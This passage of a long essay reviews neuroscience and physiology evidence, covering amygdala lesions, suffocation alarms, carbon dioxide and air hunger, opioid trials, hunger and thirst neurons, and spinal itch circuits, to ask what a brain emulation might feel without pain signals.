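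All three patients with amygdala damage panicked, compared with only three of 12 healthy volunteers who took the same breath. The researchers suggested that a healthy amygdala might normally inhibit panic. That is possible, but three patients are too few to show it convincingly. If amygdala damage made no difference, there would still be about a 4% chance that the six people who panicked would include all three patients.

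Before inhaling the gas, the women did not seem to dread it, whereas many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up. This fits other evidence that the amygdala is important for anticipating danger. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* cites a patient with damage to both amygdalae who could not acquire conditioned fear. Removing the amygdala from an emulation might therefore prevent much of its dread without preventing panic.

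Carbon dioxide acts on the airways, the blood vessels and the brain, and a strong dose can sting the nose, so the experiment did not fully rule out nociceptive input. Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* by using isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race and can make people breathless. They gave it to the two other women from the first study, identical twins known as B.G. and A.M.

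The twins received a tiny dose of the drug, then salt water, then a full dose of four micrograms, without knowing which was which. After each infusion they rated the symptoms of a panic attack from 0 to 10. The researchers counted an attack when at least four symptoms rose by five points or more. Both twins felt more anxious after the full dose, but only B.G. had a panic attack. Four of 15 healthy women also had one.

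B.G. gave her breathlessness the maximum rating of 10, while A.M. felt none. In another experiment with 14 infusions, neither twin noticed any change in her heartbeat or breathing at doses below two micrograms, whereas most healthy women noticed changes starting at half a microgram. The amygdala may therefore help people sense their own bodies, in which case its role in fear would go beyond detecting outside danger.

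These experiments don't show what happens when a person has no amygdala at all. The twins' damage was mostly in the basolateral part, and some of the central part may have survived. Their brains might also have reorganised as the disease progressed. But Khalsa and colleagues had found no sign of activity in the central part, and a small remnant would be unlikely to produce more panic than most healthy people felt.

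The damage impaired some kinds of fear far more than others, which is hard to explain if a single centre produces them all. Khalsa and colleagues suggest that the brainstem, the hypothalamus, the insula and a region next to the amygdala called the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis could all contribute to panic. *Acid–base dysregulation and chemosensory mechanisms in panic disorder* reports that destroying the periaqueductal grey greatly weakens panic-like reactions in rats, so that region might be a better target for engineers than the amygdala. But a rat that no longer runs could still be afraid, so engineers would need other evidence that the fear had gone.

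### Klein's suffocation alarm

The psychiatrist Donald Klein proposed that the brain has evolved an alarm that detects signs of suffocation, such as rising carbon dioxide, and that panic attacks are false alarms. His explanation fits S.M.'s reaction well. Del-Ben and Graeff report that carbon dioxide or sodium lactate, a salt that may affect the brain in a similar way, causes attacks in about 60% to 80% of people with panic disorder, compared with at most 20% of healthy people. People with phobias or obsessive-compulsive disorder do not have attacks in response to these substances.

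Klein's main rivals attribute panic to the circuits for learned fear. *Neuroanatomical Hypothesis of Panic Disorder, Revised* points out that a panic attack closely resembles an animal's reaction to a stimulus it has learned to fear, and places the amygdala at the centre of the network responsible. The Iowa experiment is a serious problem for this account if the account holds that panic requires the amygdala, but a smaller one if the amygdala only makes some people more likely to panic.

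The isoproterenol results are a problem for Klein's suffocation alarm theory. Unlike carbon dioxide, the drug does not make the blood more acidic, yet B.G. panicked. A.M. became anxious without feeling breathless. Klein could reply that B.G.'s strong sense of choking set off the alarm and that A.M.'s milder anxiety was not panic. Even so, a suffocation alarm is unlikely to explain every kind of panic, since some attacks do not involve breathing problems.

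Quintino-dos-Santos and colleagues describe a proposal that the lateral part of the periaqueductal grey produces suffocation-like panic, while the dorsolateral part produces the kind of panic caused by a predator. The division may not be so neat, because other researchers report that the dorsolateral part also responds to low oxygen. But the idea of several alarms fits the patients better than the idea of a single alarm.

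In a later version of Klein's theory, he and Maurice Preter suggested that the body's own opioids normally restrain both the suffocation alarm and separation distress, and that this restraint is too weak in people who panic. Quintino-dos-Santos and colleagues tested part of this idea by isolating newborn rats for three hours a day until weaning. When these rats were adults, it took 16% to 31% less electric current to make them freeze, trot, gallop or bulge their eyes than it took in undisturbed rats.

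The isolated rats were no more anxious in a maze, so the effect seems specific to panic. The experiment supports a link between early separation and later panic, but it did not test opioids or suffocation. It is also weak evidence about an adult emulation that spends a night alone. An emulation started as a newborn and raised in isolation would be a closer match to these rats.

### A heart that beats too fast

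Isoproterenol has several effects on the body, so it cannot show whether a racing heart is enough to cause anxiety. Hsueh and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, tested this more directly. They put a light-sensitive protein in the hearts of mice, then used flashes of light to speed up the heartbeat while the mice moved freely.

Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote (2023) emphasise in *Cardiac optogenetics* that the faster heartbeat made mice more cautious, but only in risky situations. In one task, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water and sometimes got a shock instead. Pacing the heart made them seek less water when there was a risk of shock. With the posterior insula also silenced, all the mice completed the task, and after a shock they returned to the lever almost as quickly as usual.

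The shock in the water task hurt, so the task doesn't show fear without nociception. But a fast heartbeat is not itself a sign of injury, and silencing the insula also made the mice more willing to enter the exposed arms of a maze, where they received no shocks. The posterior insula is also where Han and colleagues found the input that mice need to learn from a looming disc. Han's group suggests that signals from the racing heart might keep the insula active after the disc has gone.

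If that is right, the simulated body could cause fear. A programming error that made the virtual heart beat too fast could make an emulated mouse apprehensive, even if the engineers had deleted every nociceptor. They could prevent this by keeping the heartbeat steady, but that would also remove part of the mouse's normal response to danger. S.M.'s lack of fear in front of a snake suggests that an emulation's fear would depend on much more than its heart.

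### LeDoux's objection

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University, distinguishes the circuits that detect and respond to threats from the conscious feeling of fear. When Nature asked him about the Iowa patients, he said there was plenty of evidence that the amygdala contributes to threat responses, but "very little evidence that it generates the conscious experience of fear". If he is right, an emulated mouse could freeze, flee and learn without feeling afraid.

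An experiment on a 53-year-old man supports the distinction. He had an electrode in his periaqueductal grey to treat chronic pain. In *Stimulation of the human periaqueductal gray induces threat bradycardia* (2026), Klaassen, de Voogd and colleagues showed him one face that meant he might get an uncomfortable but painless shock and another that meant he was safe. With the stimulation on, his heart slowed more for the threatening face than for the safe one, and the difference was greater than with the stimulation off. An animal's heart also slows when it freezes. Stimulating a point on the edge of the periaqueductal grey had no significant effect. The man reported little fear in any condition.

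This evidence is weaker than it looks. The man rated his fear just before the task and his general anxiety before and after it, so the ratings could have missed a brief fear each time the threatening face appeared. Doctors had also chosen that current because it relieved his pain. Earlier patients felt terror when surgeons stimulated the periaqueductal grey, so activity there can accompany fear.

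If the amygdala only organised responses to danger, as LeDoux argues, one might expect S.M. to feel afraid of a knife even though her body did not react. LeDoux could answer that people partly infer their fear from their bodies, and that without an amygdala S.M. had no bodily reaction to notice. Her panic after inhaling carbon dioxide fits this answer, because the gas changed her body directly. It also shows that the amygdala is not necessary for conscious fear, but LeDoux never claimed that it was.

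These patients cannot show that the lower brain regions produce fear on their own, because they all had a working cortex. LeDoux's objection therefore matters most for emulations that include only part of a brain, such as a brainstem and hypothalamus without a cortex. It gives little reason to doubt that an emulated person could feel fear, since that person would have both the defensive circuits and whatever else conscious fear requires.

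Fear is harder to judge in a mouse, though some behaviours are better evidence than others. Mice without working alarm neurons still froze at the disc, while other mice avoided the place where researchers had activated their insular connection but did not freeze. Freezing and aversion can therefore occur separately. An engineer checking whether a change has relieved an emulated mouse's fear should look at which places the mouse avoids as well as whether it freezes.

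## What would an emulation feel if its simulated body lacked air, water or food?

An emulation could feel that it was suffocating, parched or starving without having any nociceptors. These feelings begin with interoception, the sensing of conditions inside the body such as blood gases, hydration and the state of the gut, rather than with tissue damage. An emulated brain has to get the same signals from a simulated body or from values that engineers enter. If those values are wrong, the emulation may feel a desperate need for air, water and food, even though software needs none of them.

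### Why zero is not a safe default

A living brain keeps track of its body through chemical signals, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the blood, through stretch receptors that fire when the lungs or stomach fill, and through hormones that rise and fall with the body's energy stores. According to *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds*, sensory systems in the hypothalamus, brainstem and spinal cord continuously monitor energy, salt, water and temperature.

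A silent nociceptor usually means that nothing is wrong, so engineers can delete it and expect less pain. Deleting other signals can increase suffering. The review *Obesity* explains that insulin and leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, constantly inhibit neurons that promote hunger. During a fast, both hormones fall and these neurons become active. An emulated mouse whose program left out leptin and insulin would have the hormone levels of a starving animal. An oxygen level of zero would be just as bad, though a carbon dioxide level of zero would probably cause no discomfort.

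Copying only the brain would leave out the nociceptors but would not avoid the problem, because the brain has sensors of its own. Some of the sensors for carbon dioxide are in the brainstem, the sensors for salty blood are deep in the front of the brain, and the hunger neurons are in the hypothalamus. The engineers would copy these cells with everything else, and would then have to decide what the cells detect.

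Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of the worm already combine neural activity with the mechanics of its body and its surroundings. Mechanics may be enough to make a virtual animal crawl or walk, but determining how much water is in a virtual mouse's blood requires either a model of the lungs, kidneys, gut and hormones or a list of plausible constants.

### Air hunger in people who could not move

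The textbook chapter *Dyspnea* distinguishes three kinds of breathlessness: the effort of breathing hard, which joggers notice but rarely mind; the tight chest of asthma; and air hunger, the desperate urge to breathe at the end of a long breath-hold. Chest tightness may come from irritant receptors in inflamed airways, though this is unproven. If so, engineers who counted those receptors as nociceptors might remove the tightness, but air hunger has a different source.

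When carbon dioxide rises, oxygen falls or the blood becomes more acidic, chemoreceptors increase the brainstem's drive to breathe. Once that drive is strong enough, the brainstem probably also sends a signal to higher regions, which the person feels as air hunger. Stretch receptors in the lungs counteract the feeling each time the lungs fill. Air hunger therefore grows when the drive to breathe is strong and the lungs move too little to match it. After someone holds their breath, the first big breath brings great relief, even though the carbon dioxide in their blood has not yet returned to normal.

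*Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans* (Banzett, Lansing and colleagues, 1990) tested an older theory that air hunger arises when the brain detects that the breathing muscles are doing less work than it commanded. The researchers completely paralysed four healthy volunteers without sedating them. A ventilator gave the volunteers oxygen-rich gas at a fixed rate and volume while the researchers secretly varied the carbon dioxide, and the volunteers rated their discomfort every 45 seconds.

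At a median carbon dioxide pressure of 35 torr (about 35 mmHg), the volunteers felt little or no air hunger. At 44 torr, all four reported severe air hunger, as they had at essentially the same pressure before the paralysis. Afterwards they said it was like holding their breath.

Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993) got the same result in *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*. They paralysed three people who stayed fully conscious. An inflated cuff kept the drug out of one arm, so for the first 20 to 30 minutes the participants could communicate by moving their fingers. The participants reported severe breathlessness at average pressures of 42 to 52 mmHg, depending on the test. Paralysis did not significantly change these pressures, and it did not help anyone hold their breath longer.

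Seven people is a small number, and according to *Dyspnea* they were physiologists who paralysed one another, so they knew what to expect. Expectation is unlikely to explain Banzett's results, though, because the changes in carbon dioxide were secret. Neither experiment removed the volunteers' nociceptors, and a ventilator can be uncomfortable, but the volunteers were on the ventilator throughout and felt severe air hunger only when the carbon dioxide rose. The carbon dioxide pressures were also far below those in the single breath that made S.M. panic, so irritation of the nose is unlikely to explain the feeling.

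Air hunger may be worse than pain. *Dyspnea* cites comparisons in which people found it more threatening and worrying than pain of equal intensity. Air hunger activates the amygdala, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate, and it seems to compete with pain for the brain's resources. In *Interactions Between Dyspnea and the Brain Processing of Nociceptive Stimuli*, healthy people had weaker electrical brain responses to painful laser pulses while they were short of air, though this may be because they were paying less attention to the laser.

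### How small an error would be enough

The pressure of carbon dioxide in the arteries depends on how fast the body produces the gas and how fast the lungs remove it:

P<sub>a</sub>CO<sub>2</sub> = 0.863 × VCO<sub>2</sub> / V<sub>A</sub>

VCO<sub>2</sub> is the carbon dioxide produced, in millilitres per minute, and V<sub>A</sub> is alveolar ventilation, the litres of fresh air that reach the gas-exchanging parts of the lungs each minute. The constant 0.863 converts the units to give a pressure in mmHg. A resting adult might produce 200 millilitres a minute and have an alveolar ventilation of 4.3 litres a minute, which gives a pressure of 0.863 × 200 / 4.3, or about 40 mmHg. If ventilation falls by half, to 2.15 litres, the pressure doubles to about 80 mmHg.

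A much smaller change would make someone miserable. Banzett's paralysed volunteers went from little air hunger to severe air hunger when their carbon dioxide pressure rose by 9 mmHg, from 35 to 44 mmHg. At the same rate of carbon dioxide production, that rise corresponds to a fall in ventilation of only a fifth, from 4.9 to 3.9 litres a minute. Halving the resting adult's ventilation would raise the pressure by 40 mmHg, more than four times as much.

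The equation gives the pressure after it has settled. In a living person, this takes some minutes because the body stores a lot of carbon dioxide. Most people would breathe harder long before the pressure reached 80 mmHg. An emulation could also breathe harder if its brainstem controlled simulated lungs.

The danger comes from shortcuts in the simulation. For example, a programmer might fix the breathing rate at a normal resting value but simulate the rest of the metabolism properly. If the emulated woman then went for a virtual walk and doubled her production of carbon dioxide, the pressure of carbon dioxide in her blood would double too, and she could do nothing to lower it. She would be in much the same position as the paralysed volunteers, but without anyone regularly asking her to rate what she felt.

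An emulation whose simulated body lacked air might be in distress for longer than any living person could be. Very high carbon dioxide makes people drowsy and then unconscious, and a lack of oxygen kills them. Unless the software copied the effects of high carbon dioxide and low oxygen on neurons throughout the brain, an emulation could stay awake and feel suffocated until someone noticed the error.

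### Does morphine relieve breathlessness?

If engineers cannot find such an error quickly, they might want to simulate a drug. The laboratory evidence for opioids is encouraging. Banzett, Adams and colleagues (2011), in *Using Laboratory Models to Test Treatment*, restricted the breathing of six healthy volunteers and raised their carbon dioxide until they rated their discomfort at 60% of the scale. This took a median rise of 8.5 mmHg above each person's resting level. After intravenous morphine, the same carbon dioxide pressure caused 65% less discomfort. A placebo had no effect.

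Morphine also reduces the drive to breathe, which might explain the relief. When the volunteers could breathe freely, they breathed 28% less air at the same carbon dioxide pressure after morphine. But the people whose breathing fell most did not reliably feel the most relief, so morphine may also act on the feeling more directly. The study had only six volunteers, so it could easily have missed a link between the two changes.

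Larger trials in patients have been disappointing. Most participants had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways usually caused by smoking. The Australian BEAMS trial, reported in *Effect of Regular, Low-Dose, Extended-release Morphine on Chronic Breathlessness* (2022), tested slow-release morphine for a week. The British MABEL trial gave it for 56 days, with the main comparison at day 28 (Johnson, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Morphine for chronic breathlessness (MABEL) in the UK*). In a Dutch trial, each patient received morphine, a fentanyl patch and a placebo in random order, for 11 days each (van Dijk, Mooren and colleagues, 2026, *Fentanyl or morphine for persistent dyspnoea in COPD*).

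| Trial | People compared | Drug and daily dose | Difference from placebo on a 0–10 scale (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAMS | 156, in three groups | Morphine, 8 mg | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.4) |
| | | Morphine, 16 mg | −0.3 (−1.0 to 0.4) |
| Johnson and colleagues | 140, in two groups | Morphine, 10–20 mg | 0.09 (−0.57 to 0.75) |
| van Dijk and colleagues | 38, each on both | Morphine, 20 mg | −0.08 (−0.50 to 0.34) |
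| | 39, each on both | Fentanyl patch, 12 micrograms an hour | 0.16 (−0.19 to 0.50) |

Negative numbers favour the opioid. The first two trials measured the worst breathlessness of the day, and the Dutch trial measured the average. Van Dijk and colleagues treat one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients, and none of these intervals includes a benefit larger than that. In MABEL, the morphine group had 15 serious adverse events and the placebo group had three.

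David Currow, a palliative care specialist and one of MABEL's investigators, still thinks that some patients benefit. In *Opioids fail to ease COPD breathlessness, trial finds* (Chapman, 2026), he pointed out that 76% of the Dutch participants preferred one of the opioids to the placebo before they knew which was which. Two of the three treatments were opioids, so 67% would have preferred one if they had chosen at random. With 34 people stating a preference, chance could easily explain the difference. Currow may be right that some people respond and others do not, but the Dutch results are weak evidence for it. Breathlessness fell by at least a point in 42% of patients on morphine and 46% on the placebo.

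The two sets of results may be compatible. Smallwood, Pascoe and colleagues (2024), in *Opioids for the palliation of symptoms in people with serious respiratory illness*, combined earlier trials and found that opioids eased breathlessness during exercise tests in the laboratory but not in daily life at home. Dose may partly explain the difference. In Banzett's experiment, the dose for a 70-kilogram person was about 5 milligrams into a vein, roughly equivalent to 15 milligrams by mouth, so his volunteers got about a day's supply of the trial medicine at once. Patients' breathlessness is also a mixture of air hunger, effort and tightness, and morphine may not relieve all three.

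Another possibility is that patients who feel better do more, until they are as breathless as before. In MABEL, people on morphine did about nine and a half more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In BEAMS, by contrast, people on morphine took somewhat fewer steps than those on the placebo, though this difference was not significant either.

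An emulation with the wrong carbon dioxide value would resemble Banzett's healthy volunteers more than a patient with damaged lungs, so a simulated opioid might well help. The opioid would also be safer than in a hospital, because a program can keep a simulated body supplied with oxygen however weakly it breathes. In *Low dose of morphine to relieve dyspnea in acute respiratory failure*, a trial of people with that condition, more patients needed a breathing tube with morphine than with a placebo.

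But engineers can treat air hunger more simply, by correcting the carbon dioxide value or increasing the stretch signals from the virtual lungs. Doctors have tried something similar to the second approach with inhaled furosemide, a drug that seems to make stretch receptors fire more, as if the lungs were fuller. *Dyspnea* describes growing evidence that it reduces air hunger.

### Neurons that make hunger and thirst unpleasant

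Hunger depends heavily on a small group of cells in the hypothalamus called AgRP neurons, after a protein they release. Betley and colleagues (2015) activated these neurons in mice and found that the mice came to avoid flavours and places they associated with the activation. When the neurons were silenced in hungry mice, the mice came to prefer the associated flavours and places. Betley's group concluded that the neurons provide a negative teaching signal, meaning that their activity is unpleasant and an animal learns to seek whatever makes it stop. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* also interprets the activity as the unpleasant side of hunger, at least when no food is available.

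Thirst seems to work similarly. In 2017 Allen and colleagues activated thirst neurons in the median preoptic nucleus of mice that were not thirsty. The mice worked for water, and also pressed a lever just to pause the stimulation. That year Leib and colleagues found that activating neurons in the subfornical organ, a nearby structure that senses salty blood, was unpleasant too.

AgRP hunger neurons become less active within seconds of a hungry mouse seeing or smelling food, before it has swallowed anything. Drinking reduces the activity of thirst neurons in the subfornical organ within about a minute, long before most of the water reaches the blood. In Allen's experiment, the activity of the preoptic neurons fell more gradually, as the mice earned successive sips.

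AgRP neurons are already quiet when the meal begins, which is a problem for the idea that mice eat to silence them. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers activated the neurons only before food was available. After a single session, the mice overate the food that followed the activation. The researchers concluded that AgRP neurons leave a lasting change that makes food more attractive.

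Both accounts could be right, because the experiments tested different situations. Activity in AgRP neurons seems to be unpleasant when there is no food and to make eating more rewarding when there is. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, published in October 2026, supports the second claim. Activating the neurons made mice release more dopamine in response to food, but did not raise dopamine when there was no food.

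Engineers could try deleting the AgRP neurons. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that adult mice that lose these neurons stop eating and starve to death, whereas mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally. An emulation copied from an adult would presumably stop eating too, which would do it no harm if the program kept its body well nourished. But it might also lose much of the pleasure of food, which many people would miss.

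### Calories without a meal

Engineers might reset an emulated mouse's energy reserves to full every morning instead of simulating meals. If those reserves are only a number in the program, the mouse will be as hungry as before, because no neuron detects the number. To relieve the hunger, the program also has to change the signals that AgRP neurons respond to. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* lists these signals, which include leptin, low glucose, taste, and ghrelin, a hormone that the stomach releases before meals.

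Correcting only one hunger signal in an emulated mouse may not end its hunger. Beutler and colleagues (2017) put nutrients directly into the stomachs of mice, so the mice did not see, smell or taste a meal. Their AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, still became less active and stayed that way, and the size of the drop depended on the number of calories. Several chemicals from the gut caused this drop, while leptin took hours to have an effect. The sight and taste of food therefore don't seem essential for ending hunger, provided the gut responds. If engineers corrected the leptin but not the gut signals, the emulated mouse might stay hungry for much of the day.

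The opposite mistake is to simulate the smell and taste of food but not its effect on the gut. *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information* reports that the smell of food quietens AgRP neurons only briefly, and that the lasting drop in their activity comes with satiation. An emulated mouse fed this way would get a short break from hunger each time it ate, but it might go on eating for hours without ever feeling full.

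The cues may matter more for thirst. Denton, Shade and colleagues (1999), in *Neuroimaging of genesis and satiation of thirst*, made ten men moderately thirsty by infusing a solution more than three times as salty as blood. They scanned the men's brains as the thirst developed and again after their mouths had been rinsed with water. In a review, *The role of primordial emotions in the evolutionary origin of consciousness*, Denton, McKinley and colleagues (2008) explain that drinking ends thirst quickly, although much of the water takes 10 to 15 minutes to be absorbed. The mouth and throat must therefore provide some of the relief. Correcting the salt in an emulation's blood should quieten its thirst neurons, which detect salt, but an emulated person who never swallowed anything and whose mouth still felt dry might be uncomfortable.

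### Primordial emotions and bodily commands

The physiologist Derek Denton called air hunger, thirst and hunger "primordial emotions", along with pain, the need for sleep and the urge to urinate. In his account, each combines a specific sensation with a compelling intention to do something specific. A very thirsty animal intends to drink rather than eat or mate. Sensors inside the body usually trigger these states, whereas rage or fear more often begins with something the animal sees, hears or smells.

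Denton and his colleagues also proposed that primordial emotions were the first conscious experiences to evolve, and that they depend largely on old regions deep in the brain. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman held instead that consciousness began when brains could combine sights, sounds and smells into a scene. If Denton is right, an emulated brainstem and hypothalamus with very little cortex might feel thirsty even if they could not perceive a scene.

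As evidence, Denton and colleagues discuss four children with almost no cerebral cortex who could tell familiar people from strangers and preferred some music to other music. Denton was also investigating whether such children become agitated when a drink is late and calm down once they have had it. He and his colleagues acknowledge that a lack of water might simply arouse the brainstem and make a child restless, without any feeling of thirst. They answer that if the restlessness stopped straight after a drink, before the body had absorbed much of the water, it would suggest a specific need that the child could feel. That answer is not very strong, because thirst neurons quieten soon after drinking begins, which could calm a child whether or not the child felt anything.

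The philosopher Colin Klein offers a different account of what these states have in common. *Review of Klein, Colin. What the Body Commands, The MIT Press* summarises his view that hunger, thirst, itch and the urge to breathe are commands to act, and that pain is a command to protect part of the body. Commands motivate action, which information about the body alone would not do. Air hunger fits this account well because too much carbon dioxide, too little oxygen and acidic blood are different problems that all produce the same urge, and breathing helps with each.

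Critics object that some pains do not seem to command anything useful, since protecting the body does nothing for cancer pain, headaches or menstrual cramps. Klein replies in *Imperativism* that this is a problem only if such pains contain no command at all, and commands can be useless. His reply also covers the paralysed volunteers, who had an overwhelming urge to breathe that they could not act on. But it doesn't explain why being unable to obey should feel so terrible. People ignore or fail to carry out plenty of orders without suffering, so an emulation's distress must depend on more than its body commanding it to act.

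Klein's view draws attention to emulations that have bodily urges but cannot act on them. An emulated woman who wakes up thirsty may have no mouth, no hands and no way to tell anyone. The engineers could adjust the salt in her simulated blood without consulting her, and if she is in distress they should do so at once. After that, it would be better to give her a working virtual glass of water so that she can relieve her thirst herself next time.

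## Does removing pain signals make itch worse?

Removing pain signals can make itch worse if the itch signals remain. Pain normally suppresses itch, and scratching probably relieves itch partly because it hurts a little. Mice whose nociceptors cannot release one of their main transmitters feel less pain but scratch themselves raw. People who lack the sodium channel Nav1.7, however, seem to feel neither pain nor itch. The effect on an emulated mouse would depend on which signals the engineers leave out.

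### How the spinal cord turns itch down

Itch is an unpleasant sensation that makes an animal want to scratch. It usually begins in thin sensory fibres in the skin. Some of these fibres seem to carry only itch, while others also respond to painful stimuli. Histamine activates some of them, and others respond to chloroquine, a malaria drug that researchers often use to make mice scratch.

The fibres end in the top layers of the dorsal horn, the first relay for pain. *The neuro-immune insights of itch*, a 2026 review, describes the usual path from there. Local neurons release gastrin-releasing peptide (GRP), which excites neurons that carry its receptor, GRPR. These excite projection neurons, which send the signal to the brain along the same tracts as pain signals.

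Researchers disagree about where GRP comes from. *Exploration of sensory and spinal neurons expressing gastrin-releasing peptide* reports that deleting GRP from sensory neurons reduced some kinds of itch, while destroying the spinal neurons that make GRP had no effect. Most other groups now think it comes from the spinal neurons. Either way, the signal passes through the GRPR neurons.

Pagani, Albisetti and colleagues (2019), in *How Gastrin-Releasing Peptide Opens the Spinal Gate for Itch*, found that the spinal GRP neurons also release glutamate, a fast excitatory transmitter, but normally too little to make the GRPR neurons fire. The peptide supplies the extra excitation they need. A simple emulation built from synapse counts has no peptides, so it might not itch at all, whereas a more faithful emulation would itch.

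Other neurons in the dorsal horn inhibit itch. Many of them depend on the gene Bhlhb5 and release dynorphin, one of the body's own opioids, as well as the inhibitory transmitters GABA and glycine. *Itch*, a 2023 review, reports that scratching, pain, cooling and signals from the periaqueductal grey activate these neurons. According to *Spinal and supraspinal mechanisms of chronic itch*, a painful stimulus makes sensory neurons release glutamate onto the dynorphin neurons, which then inhibit the GRPR neurons.

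### Mice that hurt but do not itch

Sun and Chen (2007) studied mice born without GRPR. *Gastrin-releasing peptide receptors in the central nervous system* reports that these mice scratched less when given itch-inducing chemicals but reacted normally to heat, pressure and inflammation. Sun and colleagues (2009) then destroyed the neurons that carry GRPR with a toxin attached to a molecule that binds to the receptor. Discover reported that these mice lost most of their itch but still reacted normally to mustard oil and capsaicin.

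A newer experiment suggests that engineers could silence these neurons without affecting pain. *Chemogenetic inhibition of Grpr- and/or Npff-expressing spinal neurons in mice* (2026) used a drug to quieten GRPR neurons and a related group. The mice scratched less after chloroquine, but the drug had no detectable effect on their sensitivity to touch after a nerve injury or on their ongoing pain, which the researchers judged by the chamber the mice preferred.

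Itch and pain may also be separable in the sensory neurons. *Advances in understanding itching and scratching* describes mice that lacked the peptide Nppb. These mice hardly scratched but responded normally to touch and pain. Another group could not reproduce some of the supporting evidence, so Nppb's role is less certain than GRPR's.

### Mice that hurt less and itch more

Yang Liu and colleagues (2010) and Lagerström and colleagues (2010) each deleted VGLUT2, a protein that loads glutamate into the packets that neurons release, from many of the sensory neurons that signal pain in mice. The mice became less sensitive to pain but scratched so much that they injured their skin. In Lagerström's mice, antihistamines reduced the scratching, and so did deleting GRPR. The excess itch therefore seems to travel along the normal itch pathway.

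Ross and colleagues (2010) deleted the Bhlhb5 gene in mice, which many of the inhibitory neurons need to survive, without altering the nociceptors. *Central circuit mechanisms of itch* reports that the mice scratched excessively and reacted more strongly to several itch-inducing chemicals. Other developmental abnormalities could have caused this, but *Dynorphin Acts as a Neuromodulator to Inhibit Itch in the Dorsal Horn* reports that briefly silencing the same neurons also increased itch. Only about 7% of dorsal horn neurons express the gene during development, so an emulation that modeled a small group of cells incorrectly could itch for no apparent reason.

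*Nociceptors use multiple neurotransmitters to drive pain* (MacDonald, Balaji and Chesler, 2025) complicates this picture. The researchers deleted VGLUT2 from the great majority of nociceptors in mice. The mice reacted less to heat, but about normally to cold, and they still licked their paws vigorously after injections of capsaicin or mustard oil. Blocking most of the nociceptors' peptides had even less effect. The researchers had to block both glutamate and peptides to make mice as insensitive to pain as mice whose nociceptors had been killed.

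An engineer who copied the glutamate experiment in software might therefore produce an emulated mouse that still felt much of its pain and itched more than before.

The mice without VGLUT2 also injured themselves, and the mice without either type of transmitter did so more severely. Mice whose nociceptors had been killed never injured themselves. The last two groups were about equally insensitive to pain, so a lack of pain cannot explain the difference. MacDonald and colleagues suspect that itch neurons were still sending signals with peptides that their method did not block, whereas killing the cells would have silenced those neurons too.

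This is a plausible explanation, but the researchers describe the difference in self-injury as anecdotal and did not measure itch. The effect of removing glutamate also depends on which cells lose it. *Glutamate in primary afferents is required for itch transmission* found that one group of itch neurons needs glutamate to pass on its own signal, so removing glutamate from those neurons should reduce itch.

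### Do people who feel no pain itch?

Whether pain-insensitive people itch depends on which gene is affected. McDermott and colleagues applied histamine to the forearms of three people without Nav1.7. Their skin flushed, which showed that some nerve endings had responded, but none of them felt itchy. One of the three had a history of injuring himself, so self-injury alone does not show that a person or a mouse itches.

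Mice without Nav1.7 also scratch less. Kühn, Kappes and colleagues (2020), in *Complementary roles of murine NaV1.7, NaV1.8 and NaV1.9 in acute itch signalling*, injected ten itch-inducing substances into mice that lacked the channel in their sensory neurons. These mice scratched 52% less in total than normal mice. *Global Nav1.7 Knockout Mice Recapitulate the Phenotype of Human Congenital Indifference* reports that mice without the channel anywhere in the body scratched little or not at all after histamine. Losing the channel seems to silence itch neurons as well as nociceptors.

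People with certain mutations in another sodium channel, Nav1.9, are the main exception. Schon and colleagues list itch as typical of this form of pain insensitivity but not of the others. *A disease mutation reveals a role for NaV1.9 in acute itch* (Salvatierra, Dong and Bosmans, 2018) describes a patient who had debilitating itch but still felt some pain.

The mutation makes the channel overactive. *Gain-of-function mutation in SCN11A causes itch and affects neurogenic inflammation* (Ebbinghaus, Tuchscherr and colleagues, 2020) explains that too much sodium leaks into the neurons at rest. This can shut down other channels the neurons need to fire, which may be why patients feel less pain. Mice with the equivalent mutation scratched more than their littermates even before they had any wounds, so the wounds did not cause the itch. The difference appeared at 9 to 12 months of age but not at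 3 to 5 months.

These patients might itch because they have too little pain to suppress the itch, or because the mutation excites the itch neurons directly. I would not treat the first explanation as established. Salvatierra and colleagues found that mice without Nav1.9 scratched less than normal, which suggests that the channel itself promotes itch.

People can lose pain without itching more, at least when their itch neurons fail too. No known group of patients closely matches the mice without VGLUT2, so nobody knows whether losing only the nociceptors' glutamate would make people itch too.

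### Why opioids cause itch

Itch is one of the most common side effects of opioids injected near the spinal cord. Sanjel, Rawal and colleagues (2026) note in *OPRM1/MRGPRX1 heterodimers drive opioid-induced itch through a peripheral mechanism* that it can trouble patients more than the pain did. Researchers have proposed at least three mechanisms for this itch.

One possible explanation for why morphine causes itch is that a variant of the mu-opioid receptor attaches to GRPR, which lets morphine activate the itch neurons. *Alternative Pre-mRNA Splicing of the Mu Opioid Receptor Gene, OPRM1* describes experiments in which mice given spinal morphine scratched less when this variant was reduced or separated from GRPR, without any loss of the drug's pain relief. A human variant can also attach to GRPR.

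Experiments in monkeys are evidence against this account. *Distinct functions of opioid-related peptides and gastrin-releasing peptide* reports that a GRPR blocker stopped scratching caused by GRP but not scratching caused by beta-endorphin, a natural opioid, while an opioid blocker did the reverse. Opioid itch in monkeys evidently does not require GRPR, although the pairing might still contribute in mice.

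According to a second account, morphine suppresses inhibitory neurons in the dorsal horn that normally restrain the itch circuit. This fits the Bhlhb5 experiments. It is also compatible with the monkey results, because neurons freed from inhibition could respond to glutamate or other transmitters even when GRPR is blocked.

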